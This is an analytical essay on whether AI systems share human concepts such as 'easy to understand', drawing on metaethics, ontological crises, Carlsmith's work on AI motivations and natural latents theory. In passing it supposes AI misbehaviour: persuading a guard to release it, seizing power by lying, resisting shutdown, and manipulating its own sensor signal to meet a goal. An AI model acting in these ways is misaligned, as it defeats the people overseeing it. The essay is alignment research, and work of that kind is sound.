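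Metaethicists, the philosophers who study what moral claims mean, are split between internalism and externalism. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 41 per cent of them accepted or leaned towards internalism and about 45 per cent externalism. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) reviews thirty years of argument and still thinks the field's central problem is that three claims seem inconsistent together: that morality is objective, that moral judgement has some necessary connection with motivation, and that Hume was right that motivation always requires a desire as well as a belief.

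Few internalists now defend the connection between moral judgement and motivation without exceptions. Smith's version holds only for people who are practically rational, so it allows for depression and weakness of will to block motivation. But a woman who has spent twenty years helping the sick and poor might decide that she has done enough and lose the motivation to continue, while still judging that she ought to. This case is a problem even for Smith's version. Some internalists answer that her present judgement counts as moral because it is connected to earlier ones that did move her. Others hold that a belief is moral only if beliefs with that content motivate people in the believer's community. On this last view, an unmoved AI that learned its moral vocabulary from people might have moral beliefs, if it counts as belonging to their community.

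Dung's main point is that internalism cannot rule out a dangerous AI. Suppose an AI declares that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. A strict internalist concludes that the AI never sincerely judged killing to be wrong. Internalism therefore limits how we may describe the AI, but it does not predict what the AI will do.

The dispute hardly matters for the concept "easy to understand". The encyclopedia contrasts moral judgements with ordinary factual ones, such as the belief that an antibiotic will cure an infection, which motivates a person only if they also want to cure an infection. The judgement that a proof is easy to understand is also an ordinary factual one, so everyone in the debate can accept that a system might judge ease accurately and be indifferent to it. They would disagree only about concepts such as "good" or "wrong", which an internalist would say a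 system has only if it has the corresponding motive.

### Patients who know the answer

In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003), Adina Roskies used evidence from neurology to argue that any version of internalism strong enough to be interesting is false. Her counterexamples were people with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region low in the front of the brain. They do well on standard tests of intelligence and reasoning, and they make moral judgments that agree with other people's but do not reliably act on those judgments. They also lack the change in skin conductance that emotionally charged material normally causes, which Roskies takes as evidence that the motivation is absent.

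Critics have variously argued that the patients lack moral concepts, that they use moral words only in an "inverted commas" sense, to report what other people call right or wrong, and that they are motivated after all. Michael Cholbi gave a less common reply. He accepted that the patients understand moral concepts and reason normally with them, but suggested that they may suppose the moral claims they reason from without believing them.

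Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, answered Cholbi with an example. Someone who accepts only the conditional claim that selling people is wrong if enslaving them is wrong cannot answer the question "Is it wrong to sell human beings?", because the answer depends on whether enslaving people is wrong. The patients do answer such questions, and they give the usual answers, so they must hold some moral claims unconditionally. Cholbi could call these claims suppositions, but he would then need a reason other than their failure to motivate for denying that they are beliefs.

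Her proposed explanation is that people need the ventromedial cortex to acquire moral concepts, but not to keep or use them, and that the damage cuts the path from moral thinking to the systems behind emotion and action. She compares the patients to people with damage to the hippocampus, who struggle to form new memories but keep the old ones.

If she is right, the patients are human examples of a concept being present but having no effect. I would not rely on them too heavily.

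The evidence compares patients' verdicts with their conduct and skin responses. It does not include the more direct test of changing a patient's verdict and seeing whether their conduct changes too. A person might also be weakly motivated without a measurable skin response.

Another part of her account gives less support to the idea that an AI could understand morality without caring about it. Damage to the same region early in life prevents people from learning moral concepts in the first place. If people need the motivational connection to learn these concepts, a mind that never had it might not acquire them unless it could learn them some other way.

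Dung mentions psychopaths as possible real-world amoralists, people who know what is wrong and don't care. Their bad conduct alone doesn't establish this, because bad conduct can also come from gaps in moral knowledge or from poor self-control. Dung also discusses Peter Railton, who cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence that moral learning and other learning depend on each other. Roskies separates her patients from psychopaths because psychopaths seem unable to distinguish moral rules, such as the rule against hitting people, from conventional ones, such as a dress code. Researchers dispute whether psychopaths have this difficulty. If they do, they lack part of the descriptive concept too, so their case cannot show that the motive can be missing on its own.

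### Colour without sight

People born blind are a better guide to whether someone can learn a concept by an unusual route. They learn from conversation that ripe bananas are yellow and that curtains fade in the sun. A man born blind may wear black to a funeral because he knows what the other mourners would think of a yellow suit. He can describe things by colour, and colour affects his choices, but nothing has ever looked black to him.

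Philosophers disagree about whether a blind man has the concept of black. Some would say he has the concept but hasn't mastered it, and others that he has an idea of black but not the concept. The same question arises about Mary, who in a well-known thought experiment grows up in a black-and-white room and learns about colour from books. Some of the disagreement goes away if we separate applying the concept to one's own experience from applying it to other people's. The blind man can know a good deal about how colours look to sighted people and let this guide him, but he lacks the use of "looks black to me".

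An AI that doesn't experience effort could understand "easy for people" the way a blind man understands colour. The comparison is imperfect, because a blind man shares nearly every other kind of experience with the people who taught him about colour. He has searched for things by touch and been startled by sounds, so he can model sight on those experiences. It is unclear what an AI could use instead when it learns about tiredness.

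### Knowing about fitness and not pursuing it

Inclusive genetic fitness measures how well an organism gets copies of its genes into later generations. It counts the organism's own offspring plus the extra offspring its relatives have because of its help, with each relative's offspring weighted by how close the relation is. Each extra child of a full brother counts as one half. Giving up one child so that a brother can have three more would raise a person's fitness, because three halves is more than one.

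Natural selection shaped human desires according to their effects on something like inclusive fitness, but nobody had the concept until biologists developed it in the 1960s. Anyone can now learn it, apply it to other animals and work out roughly how their own decisions affect it, so they have both of the descriptive abilities in the table. Yet hardly anyone uses it to plan a family, and most men who learn that donating sperm would raise their fitness do not start donating. People want sex, food, status and the company of their children. Pursuing these things tended to raise fitness in the past but often does not today. Contraception, for example, lets people have sex with little chance of conceiving.

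Yudkowsky and others use this history to warn that AI might likewise come to understand what its makers wanted and pursue something else. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that selection could not have directed human motives at the concept of fitness, because humans did not have that concept. AI systems, by contrast, learn from a vast amount of human writing early in training, so they probably have concepts such as helpfulness and honesty well before training ends. Carlsmith thinks this makes such concepts more likely to end up in the systems' motives, though he accepts that a system can know what the words mean without being moved by them.

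The case of fitness supports that last qualification. People's indifference to fitness shows that learning a concept does not by itself create a motive, even when the concept describes the process that produced the learner. But the case is weak evidence of how likely the outcome is, because sixty years is far too short for selection to attach a desire to a new concept. An AI's developers can keep training it after it has acquired the concept.

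### How a genome could make anyone care

Even with more time, selection would have faced another obstacle, which alignment researcher Alex Turner describes in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Suppose engineers want to build an AI that values trees. The AI will learn a concept of a tree during training, but the engineers cannot know before training which parts of the network will encode it or how. So they cannot write a rule in advance that finds the concept and attaches a reward to it.

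Turner argues that the genome has the same problem with the human brain. People learn most of their concepts after birth, and the concept of death probably does not form in a place that genes could specify beforehand. So the genome cannot directly build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes people afraid. He says the same of circuits for detecting that someone is thinking about their family, seeking power or considering an affair. But signals from the senses arrive at fixed places, so genes could connect a simple detector of cute faces to cells in the retina and have it trigger a reward.

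This leaves three possibilities: evolution found a solution that AI engineers could copy, it found one they could not copy, or it never solved the problem. Turner favours the third, which would mean that human values grow from fairly simple innate machinery combined with learning. He first put the chance that the genome can reach several such mental events at about 4 per cent, raised it to 8 after a conversation, and later lowered it to 3.

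Turner argues that genes can't rely on learned concepts forming in the same places relative to one another, because people born blind develop dramatically different functional areas in the brain. A genetically specified circuit that depended on the concept of a person being where it is in sighted people would fail to detect it in blind people, yet blind people care about others. Researchers who study the internals of AI systems should expect a similar problem, since two networks could have the same concept in different places.

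Several readers thought Turner had underrated evolution. One described a method called proxy matching, in which a crude innate detector responds to roughly the right thing early on and a learned concept gradually takes over. In imprinting, for example, a duckling follows a suitable moving object soon after hatching. That object is normally its mother, but the method can fail, and a duckling that meets a person first may follow the person. Another reader imagined a genome that stores a few compressed pictures of trees and, once the brain has formed, searches for the cell that responds to them most strongly. This reader did not think this really happens, but it is close to how researchers train a probe on labelled examples.

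A third reply was that evolution connected the large learning brain to much older systems for regulating hunger and avoiding danger. On this view, the brain senses these systems from the inside as hunger or fear. Genes then only have to make hunger something to get rid of, and the learned concepts of bread, shops and money become attached to it. This is more convincing for food than for love of family, where it is harder to say which bodily signal would play the same role.

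The disagreement is mostly about what counts as direct access. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guessed that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of code, while describing everything an adult likes or wants would take millions or billions. On either view, people come to care about many things that their genes never specified. A concept can be missing from the original reward and still become a motive, so researchers cannot determine an AI's motives just from what its developers rewarded.

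The reply about the body also suggests why the concept "hard for me" comes naturally to people. Children feel bodily signals such as strain and tiredness long before they learn any words for difficulty, so the concept can build on them. A language model would need some other signal that a task is hard for it, and its training would have to give it a reason to respond to that signal.

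## The argument that a capable system could lack such a concept

A language model that gets no signal that a task is hard for it may have no use for the concept "hard for me". Yudkowsky went further and suggested that a capable AI might have no notion of "easy to understand", in which case ease could not be part of its goals either. He did not give his full reasoning, but his comment, the replies to it and some older work on specifying an AI's goals together give a five-step argument.

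1. Some concepts are reflective: their boundaries depend on the internals of the mind that uses them.
2. A system with different internals has no use for the same boundary in its own case.
3. Such a system can still predict people, either with other categories or with a finer model than people use.
4. The system's goals consist of its own native concepts.
5. So when people state a goal using the reflective concept, the goal attaches to something else in the system. The difference shows where no human is present for the system to predict.

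### Concepts that depend on the speaker

One way to check whether a concept is reflective is to imagine giving its user a different brain and leaving the rest of the world alone. If a physicist woke up with a new brain, the same particles would still be gluons, but different foods might be appealing to her. One participant in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* sorted the two concepts the same way, counting "appealing" as reflective and "gluon" as not reflective.

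The same participant counted "marriage" as not reflective, which is less obvious. The concept depends on human minds in general, since there might be no marriages if everyone's brain changed, but it does not depend on the particular mind applying it. A registrar with a new brain would still find the same couples in the register, and a system with nothing like a human brain could learn the concept from the law.

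Another participant objected that anyone can restate a reflective concept as facts about the speaker. When Alice calls a proof easy, she means roughly that she can follow it quickly and without much concentration. That is a fact about Alice, like her height, and a stranger could establish much of it by timing her. The participant thought that people could learn in the same way what an alien species finds easy, without using any of the mental processes they use to examine themselves.

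Outsiders can also use reflective concepts such as "easy for Alice", which limits what the first step of the argument can show. But these concepts are harder for outsiders to apply. Alice can find out whether a proof is easy for her just by trying to read it. An outsider needs measurements or a theory of how Alice reads, so an outsider can at best derive the concept, and its definition may be long.

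Another doubt was about Yudkowsky's claim that human values are heavily reflective. A zoologist can describe what an animal species values without any reflection, so it was unclear why human values should be different. The reply in the discussion was that much of what people want for its own sake concerns their own experience, such as being happy or free from pain, and that people also want some control over their own futures. A robot that tries to minimise the amount of blue in the universe has to consider itself only if it is blue. This contrast is fair, but it shows only that human values are about what goes on inside people. A system could in principle track people's pain as carefully as the robot tracks blue.

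### What a different mind would have instead

One reader of the post illustrated the second step by suggesting that an AI might think about power consumption or the number of processes it has to run, where a person would think about the willpower a task will take. Another reader added that an AI would also have different senses and means of acting.

One reader objected that people also differ from one another, so if a mismatch in reflective concepts is dangerous, a powerful human assistant should be dangerous for the same reason. The reply was that human brains share most of their architecture, so large mismatches would need something unusual, such as brain damage or a genetic quirk that prevents suffering. That makes the difference between an AI and a person a matter of degree. The reader then asked how much difference is too much, which the argument does not establish.

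The second step also does not distinguish the claim that an AI would draw the boundary of "hard for me" in a different place from the bolder claim that it would have no such concept at all. The first claim is almost certainly true. A pocket calculator can instantly multiply two eight-digit numbers, which most ten-year-olds cannot do, but it cannot retell a story, which most of them can. The case for the bolder claim is weaker, because any system with a limited budget of computation can benefit from estimating how much of it a problem will use. Yudkowsky proposed the bolder claim only as a possibility.

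Wentworth returned to the example about a year and a half later, in a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. His first reaction was "yeah duh", because he thought it obvious that an AI won't use the concept internally in a human-like way. He had trouble seeing why anyone would think otherwise, and guessed that Yudkowsky was used to beginners who imagine AI systems as people. But he also thought, though not confidently, that "easy for a human to understand" might be a natural concept for predicting humans, even for a nonhuman mind. So the two largely agree on the second step.

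### A gap between the system's own case and its goals

The first two steps are about concepts that a system applies to itself, but the conclusion is about goals that people give it, which usually concern other people.

A system that lacks a concept for its own case does not always lack it for others, and nobody in the discussion argued that it does. A person who keeps tropical fish can care whether the water is too acidic for them without having a concept of "too acidic for me to breathe". Likewise, an AI can write clearly without any notion of its own effort. One reader came close to this point by imagining an AI that could not self-reflect but could still review its plans and judge whether people would understand them.

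The gap in the argument might be filled by the psychological claim that a mind can come to care about an experience in others only through a similar experience of its own. Something like this may be true of how people acquire sympathy, but the argument gives no reason to expect it of a trained network. Without that claim, the first two steps show only that an AI would not get the concept "easy for people" by consulting its own case. Whether it gets the concept in some other way depends on how it predicts people.

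### Predicting people without using their concepts

The imaginary AI that models the world in quantum fields is the purest example of the third step. It has no separate concept of a pupil, a proof or a word. To predict which of two proofs a class will prefer, it calculates how the fields develop after each one and identifies the movements of air that a human would hear as "that was easy". Its model contains simulated humans, but its own reasoning uses no human concepts. To give it an instruction about ease, its builders would have to specify ease in terms of quantum fields.

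Such a system could do well in exams. Wentworth noted that exam coaches tell students to work out which answer the grader will mark correct, instead of taking each question literally. An AI could go further and predict the grader's behavior by treating the grader as a physical object, though Wentworth said he was playing devil's advocate.

The main objection is that lacking such a concept would be too inefficient for any real system. Language models have limited parameters and limited time for each word, and training rewards whatever predicts text well within those limits. If a pupil in a story finds a lesson hard, she is more likely to look out of the window, ask her brother for help, get a low mark and say that she hates algebra. A network that works out once how hard the lesson is for her, and uses the result in all these predictions, does far less work than one that starts again for each.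 The same would be true of millions of other passages, which is a strong reason to expect a language model to represent something close to "hard for her".

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on which concepts advanced AI systems will acquire, raises an even more direct possibility, that learning a human language simply is learning the concepts it specifies. The essay treats this as partly correct but does not develop it.

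A defender of the third step can answer that training rewards a short route to human behaviour, which need not involve human concepts. One commenter on Wentworth's post rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis but expects powerful AI to understand people very well. The commenter argues that the human picture of the world leads to some prediction errors, and that any mind that makes far fewer must use a different picture. The AI could keep a model of the flawed human picture to predict humans, and do its own thinking in other terms.

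The work needed to use a concept does not clearly favour either familiar or alien concepts. Calculating a cannonball's flight takes far more work with quantum mechanics than with classical mechanics, which favours familiar concepts. But a more advanced concept sometimes makes a hard problem simple, as students of mathematics regularly discover. According to the essay on alien concepts, the outcome will therefore depend on the kind of concept. An AI's concepts in physics and mathematics will probably move away from human ones, since people themselves keep replacing theirs. But once a system has learned to pick out dogs reliably, there may be no better way to do it than by the features people use. The essay also describes concepts that people invent for a purpose, such as "pawn", which would never occur to anyone not already playing chess.

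Like "pawn", "easy to understand" is a concept that is useful for some purposes and not others. An AI that only designed bridges might never need it, but it is useful to a chatbot that answers questions and to any system that must predict what students, customers or reviewers will write. The third step of the argument therefore looks weak for systems that learn from human language, even without Wentworth's mathematics of natural latents, which gives conditions under which two systems must share a concept.

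### Whether such a system could use human science

Another participant objected that an AI with a wholly foreign ontology would be much less dangerous than people assume. If it could not understand what people want, it could not understand what they have written about electrons either. Even with every physics textbook, it could not tell what the words and symbols referred to. It would have to develop science from the beginning, and experiments take time however fast the AI thinks. The participant guessed that such an AI might need decades or centuries before it could stop people from unplugging it. If it did understand some human concepts, it could use them to learn the rest, including human values. The participant accepted that understanding those values would not make the AI share them.

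This is a good reply to Yudkowsky's 2022 description of an AI with no recognisable thoughts, but it is weaker against his later position. He now grants that an AI might well have the concept of an electron, and so could use physics textbooks. The remaining question is whether its ontology lacks certain reflective concepts. For example, a reader could follow a textbook's equations perfectly without understanding the remark that a proof is easy.

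The objection is stronger when the task involves people. One reader asked whether an AI without the concept "easy to understand" would be good at persuading a guard to release it, since it might choose arguments too complicated for the guard to follow. The quantum-field AI would avoid this problem by simulating the guard. An AI with realistic computing power would need a less computationally demanding way to tell which arguments the guard can follow, and that would be a concept of ease, at least in the descriptive sense. Such an AI is therefore unlikely to be very persuasive without the concept.

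### Diamonds made of something else

The fourth step is that a system's goals are built from its native concepts. A machine that maximises paperclips must have a concept of paperclips in its model of the world, because otherwise it could not tell which outcomes contain more of them.

Alignment researchers usually illustrate the difficulty with an example about diamonds. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on a website that explains AI alignment, describes the problem of programming an AI with unlimited computing power to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal seems exact because a diamond consists of carbon atoms that each bond to four others, but the programmers may not know what carbon atoms ultimately consist of or how the AI's model represents them.

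Arbital illustrates this with programmers who know about atoms but nothing smaller. They build an AI that considers only universes made of such atoms. Its model represents a carbon atom as the number 6, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds to. The programmers tell the AI to maximise the number of 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s.

The AI then sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. A human chemist would conclude that carbon atoms are nuclei with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would still want diamonds. The AI cannot conclude this because none of its hypotheses allow atoms to have parts. Its simplest remaining explanation is that the universe contains an enormous computer, built of atoms without parts, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the AI's camera. The AI therefore tries to increase the amount of diamond outside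 the simulation, and would not value the diamonds in a jeweller's window. It is not obvious what it would do in pursuit of this goal.

A more flexible AI would replace its model, but its old goal may no longer be well defined in the new model's ontology. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. His example is an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. In a quantum model, atoms are neither basic nor sharply defined, and the agent's new ontology may not include them.

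One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal entirely in terms of the agent's sensor inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and an agent whose goal depends only on a signal may try to manipulate that signal. For example, an AI with a goal about diamonds could meet it by putting pictures of diamonds in front of its camera.

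De Blanc proposed translating the goal instead. Call the old ontology O₀ and the new one O₁, and let U be the agent's utility function, which gives each state in O₀ a number for how good it is. He looks for a map φ that takes each state in O₁ to a probability distribution over the states in O₀. The value of a new state s is then the average value of the old states it might correspond to:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U(r)

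where the sum runs over every old state r.

De Blanc finds φ by using the fact that both ontologies model the same world. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, translate the result back, and get nearly the same answer as by predicting in the new model directly. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and the two models should give matching predictions of what the agent will see. A search program adjusts φ and a second map, from old states to new ones, to minimize the total disagreement. De Blanc measures this disagreement by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

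He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table below shows the best result from ten runs of the search. The last column applies the same map to a second goal, standing as near the middle as possible, which in the four-cell corridor meant either of the two inner cells.

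| Cell in the new corridor | Corresponding old cell | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The translation gives the natural answer for de Blanc's own goal, and the agent goes to the right end. It does not give the natural answer for the goal of being near the middle. Cell 3 is now the exact middle, so a person with that goal would presumably prefer it, but the translated goal does not distinguish between cells 2, 3 and 4. The old corridor had no exact middle, so the old ontology could not express a preference for it, and mapping back to that ontology cannot add one.

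De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It covers only models with a finite number of states and becomes too slow for large ones. Arbital treats finding a general formula for such translations as an open problem, and says some translations require a judgement about what matters. Once a diamond-maximising AI knows about neutrons, it has to decide whether carbon-14, a heavier form of carbon, counts towards its goal. People face a similar decision about how far to extend their concern for persons to chimpanzees, which have only some of the relevant mental abilities.

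The concept of ease could divide into several concepts in the same way. An AI that studied readers closely might find that following each step of a proof, being able to use the result and feeling confident about it are separate conditions, and that readers often meet some without the others. An instruction to make the proof "easy to understand" would not specify which condition the AI should aim for.

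### How often goals come loose

Ontological crises may be less severe than the diamond example suggests. A realistic AI would use a model with several levels, as engineers do when they use aerodynamics to think about wings and chemistry to think about atoms, so a discovery about quarks need not change the level that represents diamonds. A former MIRI researcher recalled that Yudkowsky was fairly optimistic and expected the problem to be solved along the way as AI improved, because the idea of carbon atoms in a diamond is stable. But a model with several levels also makes some crises more likely, since the AI may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers any new physics.

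The fourth step is hard to deny. If ease affects a system's choices, then the system's computation must represent ease and use it, which is what makes a concept native. But a system may have many native concepts, including ones it acquired in order to predict people. If "easy for a human" is one of them, the fourth step gives no reason to think it is missing from the system's goals.

Carlsmith argues that a language model learns concepts such as honesty before developers train its conduct, which makes those concepts more likely to end up in its motives. He also notes that fairly simple training has easily produced behaviour that people recognise as helpful, and that this behaviour carries over reasonably well to new situations. Researchers who look inside models often find recognisable concepts too, though Carlsmith warns that these are the ones they are most likely to notice.

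His point makes it less likely, but not impossible, that the concept is missing from the system's motives. Training strengthens whatever produces the rewarded behaviour, and several concepts may produce it equally well. When raters reward clear explanations, the model might come to favour text that readers understand, text that raters approve of or text that resembles a good textbook. All three are human concepts that it could have learned from reading. Early exposure to such concepts makes it likely that the model's motives involve some human concept, but it is much weaker evidence that they involve the one the developers intended.

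### When nobody is there to ask

A builder might try to avoid the problem by having the AI defer to people. The builder tells it to write what readers would call easy, instead of giving it a definition of "easy". In Wentworth's discussion, the example was an instruction to optimise a company in a way that people would accept after long deliberation. A sceptic argued that an AI could easily work out what people mean by "the company" or "accept" by predicting what they would say if asked.

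Another participant replied that this works only as long as there is a person to predict. When readers are present, even the quantum-field AI can be right about them, because what they say will correct its mistakes. But suppose it writes ten thousand medical leaflets overnight and sends them to patients' homes without anyone checking them first. The patients have no chance to respond before the leaflets go out, so the system has to judge what they would have said using whatever it learned in training to use in place of human approval.

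In training, developers reward outputs that match human judgements, but a system could produce matching outputs in many ways. The participant imagined a system that learned to predict a philosopher's opinions by predicting the sound waves in a certain part of the room. After the philosopher left, the system could still predict those waves perfectly, but its predictions would be unrelated to philosophy.

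The sceptic thought this was only the familiar worry that a trained system may fail in new situations. The participant called it "malgeneralization" instead, because the system need not make any mistake by its own standards. The sceptic had two better replies. The first was that a person could perhaps always be present, although the participant doubted that anyone could oversee everything a widely used system does. The second was that the system would have constantly practised reading a philosopher's opinions out of a simulation, since that is how it would have learned to predict philosophy books. A system with so much practice on absent authors seems unlikely to depend on sound waves in a room.

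Deferring to people reduces the number of shared concepts an AI needs, but some are still necessary. An AI that correctly represents "human" and "what this human would say" can use them to recover thousands of other concepts. If it gets those two wrong, every goal that depends on them will be wrong too. Arbital describes an AI that plans to consult its programmers whenever it becomes unsure of its goal. If its instructions define programmers as objects made of carbon atoms, and it can find only quantum fields, it can no longer identify them.

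### Whether the difference would matter

If all five steps hold, the AI pursues something slightly different from what people mean. In Wentworth's extreme case, which he did not think was the most likely, an AI that wanted humans around would replace them with something that took fewer resources and still fitted its own category of "human". One commenter was not sure that this would make the future worthless, because even the oddest thing that fits the category might still be human in the ways that matter, as a person copied into a computer might be.

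Carlsmith makes a more general case that safe conduct may not require human-like concepts. He imagines two AIs. One cares about honesty, and the other about "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other situations. Given an opportunity to seize power by lying, the honest AI refuses. The other AI will refuse too unless the two concepts differ in this situation, and the fact that they differ in some situations does not show that they differ in this one. People's concepts of honesty also vary in strange hypothetical cases, but people still trust one another in ordinary ones.

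Carlsmith compares this to recognising cats. Tiny changes that no person would notice can make an image classifier mislabel a picture, so its concept of a cat is not quite the human one, but it still classifies most new photographs correctly. Finding the most cat-like image possible is a much harder test, because the search will lead towards images on which the two concepts differ. He thinks an AI's refusal to lie or to resist shutdown would work more like classification, because the AI only has to recognise certain actions as unacceptable and choose among the rest.

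An AI might use its own version of "easy to understand" to reject confusing drafts, then choose the most accurate of the rest. If its version differed slightly from the human concept, an occasional bad draft would get through. If the AI instead searched for the text with the highest score for ease, it might produce something no reader would recognise as an explanation, such as one familiar word repeated a hundred times.

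This is the strongest reply to the fifth step, because one can accept the mismatch and still deny that it leads to disaster. According to Carlsmith, nobody has yet produced a serious argument that a slightly wrong set of constraints on action would probably lead an AI to seize power. Yudkowsky and others have argued for a similar claim about long-term goals, but an AI that pursues a long-term goal has a reason to gain power whatever the goal is, while an AI that merely avoids dishonest actions does not.

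Carlsmith qualifies the reply heavily. He finds it quite plausible that current systems have strange motives, and says that relying on such motives to keep a superhuman AI safe would be extremely dangerous. Unfamiliar concepts also make it harder to predict what a system will do in a new situation. An AI with a long-term goal may look for actions that its constraints happen to permit, including those permitted only because its concepts differ from human ones. In his example, a version of the ontological crisis, an AI learns to avoid lying while it thinks in something like Newtonian terms. It then moves to something like quantum mechanics, and its concept of a lie no longer applies to the world in the same way.

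## When two systems must share a concept

De Blanc's method finds the best available translation of an agent's old goal into its new model, but that translation may still be poor. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when an agent can be certain in advance that its concept can be faithfully translated into another agent's concepts, whatever those are.

Two systems can agree in their predictions without sharing concepts. As the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out, two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions with entirely different internal structures, much like the number player and the grid player. Yet people often translate concepts successfully. A baby can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so Wentworth and Lorell infer that the baby has already narrowed the possible meanings to a few before it hears the word.

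### Mediation and redundancy

Two agents, Alice and Bob, model the same pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, such as two long runs of flips of one coin. Each agent's model also contains a latent, a hidden variable that the agent infers and does not observe. Alice's latent Λ_A and Bob's latent Λ_B may be completely different, but the theory assumes that the two agents give every possible result the same probability:

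P(X₁, X₂ | Alice's model) = P(X₁, X₂ | Bob's model)

It also assumes that each latent satisfies **mediation**:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The latent accounts for everything the two observations have in common, so an agent that knows the latent learns nothing more about X₂ from seeing X₁.

**Redundancy** requires that either observation alone is enough to work out the latent:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

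In a photograph of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is roughly redundant across small patches of it, since any one patch shows the colour. The colour probably does not mediate between the patches, because they also share the lighting. A natural latent satisfies both conditions, redundancy and mediation. The temperature of a gas comes close, because you can measure it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once you know it, you learn almost nothing about one portion by examining a distant one.

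### Why the translation must exist

The central theorem is that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's if Alice's is redundant across the observations and Bob's mediates between them.

To see why, suppose Bob's latent is fixed at some value. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so anything Alice calculates from X₁ alone is independent of anything she calculates from X₂ alone. But she can calculate her own latent from either one, and the two results always agree. Two independent quantities always agree only if neither varies, just as two separately rolled dice match every time only if every face on both dice shows the same number. So for each value of Bob's latent, Alice's latent can have only one value.

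The converse also holds. Suppose Alice wants this guarantee for every latent Bob might use. Bob could use the raw observation X₁ as his latent, because it trivially mediates between itself and X₂, or he could use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is redundancy. So among latents that mediate, only natural latents provide the guarantee. If both agents use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so the agents have the same concept even if they represent it differently.

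Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. Let ε_med be the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Bob's latent is known, and let ε_red be the most uncertainty about Alice's latent that either observation leaves. Then

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2 × ε_red

where the left side is the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains for someone who knows Bob's. The errors add up without multiplying, so two nearly natural concepts translate into each other nearly perfectly.

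### A coin of unknown bias

If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and someone flips it 1,000 times, either half of the results will usually give an estimate of its bias between 0.56 and 0.64. The standard error of an estimate from n flips is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the chance of heads, so for 500 flips it is at most √(0.25/500), or about 0.022. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly. It is also roughly redundant, because both halves give nearly the same estimate. Treating each flip as a separate observation would work badly, since one flip provides very little information about the bias.

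Bob may have no variable for the bias. He might store the first 500 results as a list, or count the heads and predict the next flip with the formula (heads + 1)/(flips + 2), which is right if he starts out thinking every bias equally likely. Anyone can still recover the bias to within a few hundredths from his list, his count, or any other latent that explains why the two halves resemble each other.

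Wentworth and Lorell work out a version in bits. Carol flips a coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about the first batch's more common side, compared with a full bit for someone who knows nothing about the coin.

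The theorem shows that the bias is derivable from Bob's latent, but not that it is native to Bob, who may never do the division. The reason to expect a native concept is that it saves storage. A list of 500 flips takes 500 bits to store, whereas the number of heads takes about 9. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so Wentworth and Lorell expect systems to settle on it when they have to compress what they know. It is also the largest redundant variable, so it should suit systems that must cope with losing any one input. The theorem makes both expectations plausible but does not prove them.

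### No two runs agree exactly

The bias has infinitely many decimal places, and no finite number of flips can determine them all, but rounding makes the two halves of the 1,000 flips more likely to give the same value. If all biases are equally likely and we estimate the bias to the nearest tenth from each half, the two estimates will differ about one time in five. If we record only which side came up more often in each half, the results will differ about one time in forty. Coarser rounding therefore makes the results match more often, but the rounded value explains less of what the halves have in common.

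Information theorists studied both sides of this trade-off in the 1970s, as *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* explains. Gács and Körner measured the most information that two observers, each using only their own data, can calculate and be certain to agree on. Wyner measured the least information that a variable must contain to explain the whole connection between the two sets of data. Suppose Alice sees a random bit and Bob sees a copy that is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

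| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| What both can calculate with certain agreement | 0 |
| What one observation tells about the other | 0.531 |
| What a full explanation of the connection must contain | 0.873 |

An exact natural latent exists only when the three quantities are equal, and a tiny amount of noise can make them unequal. If there is a 1 per cent chance that an independent coin flip replaces Bob's bit, the first quantity drops from 1 bit to 0, while the second drops only to 0.955 bits.

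*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) shows that longer runs do not remove this difficulty for the coin. Once Alice has estimated the bias from her own run, a second run of the same length doubles her data and divides her standard error by √2. This adds half a bit of information about the bias, however long the runs are. For observations that follow bell curves and match almost perfectly, the best compromise still leaves both errors at about a fifth of a bit. The post concludes that an AI's version of a shared concept will always differ a little from the human version, and that the important question is how large the difference is for the concepts people care about. For the coin, half a bit is the difference between a standard error of 0.022 and one of 0.016, which few users of the concept would notice.

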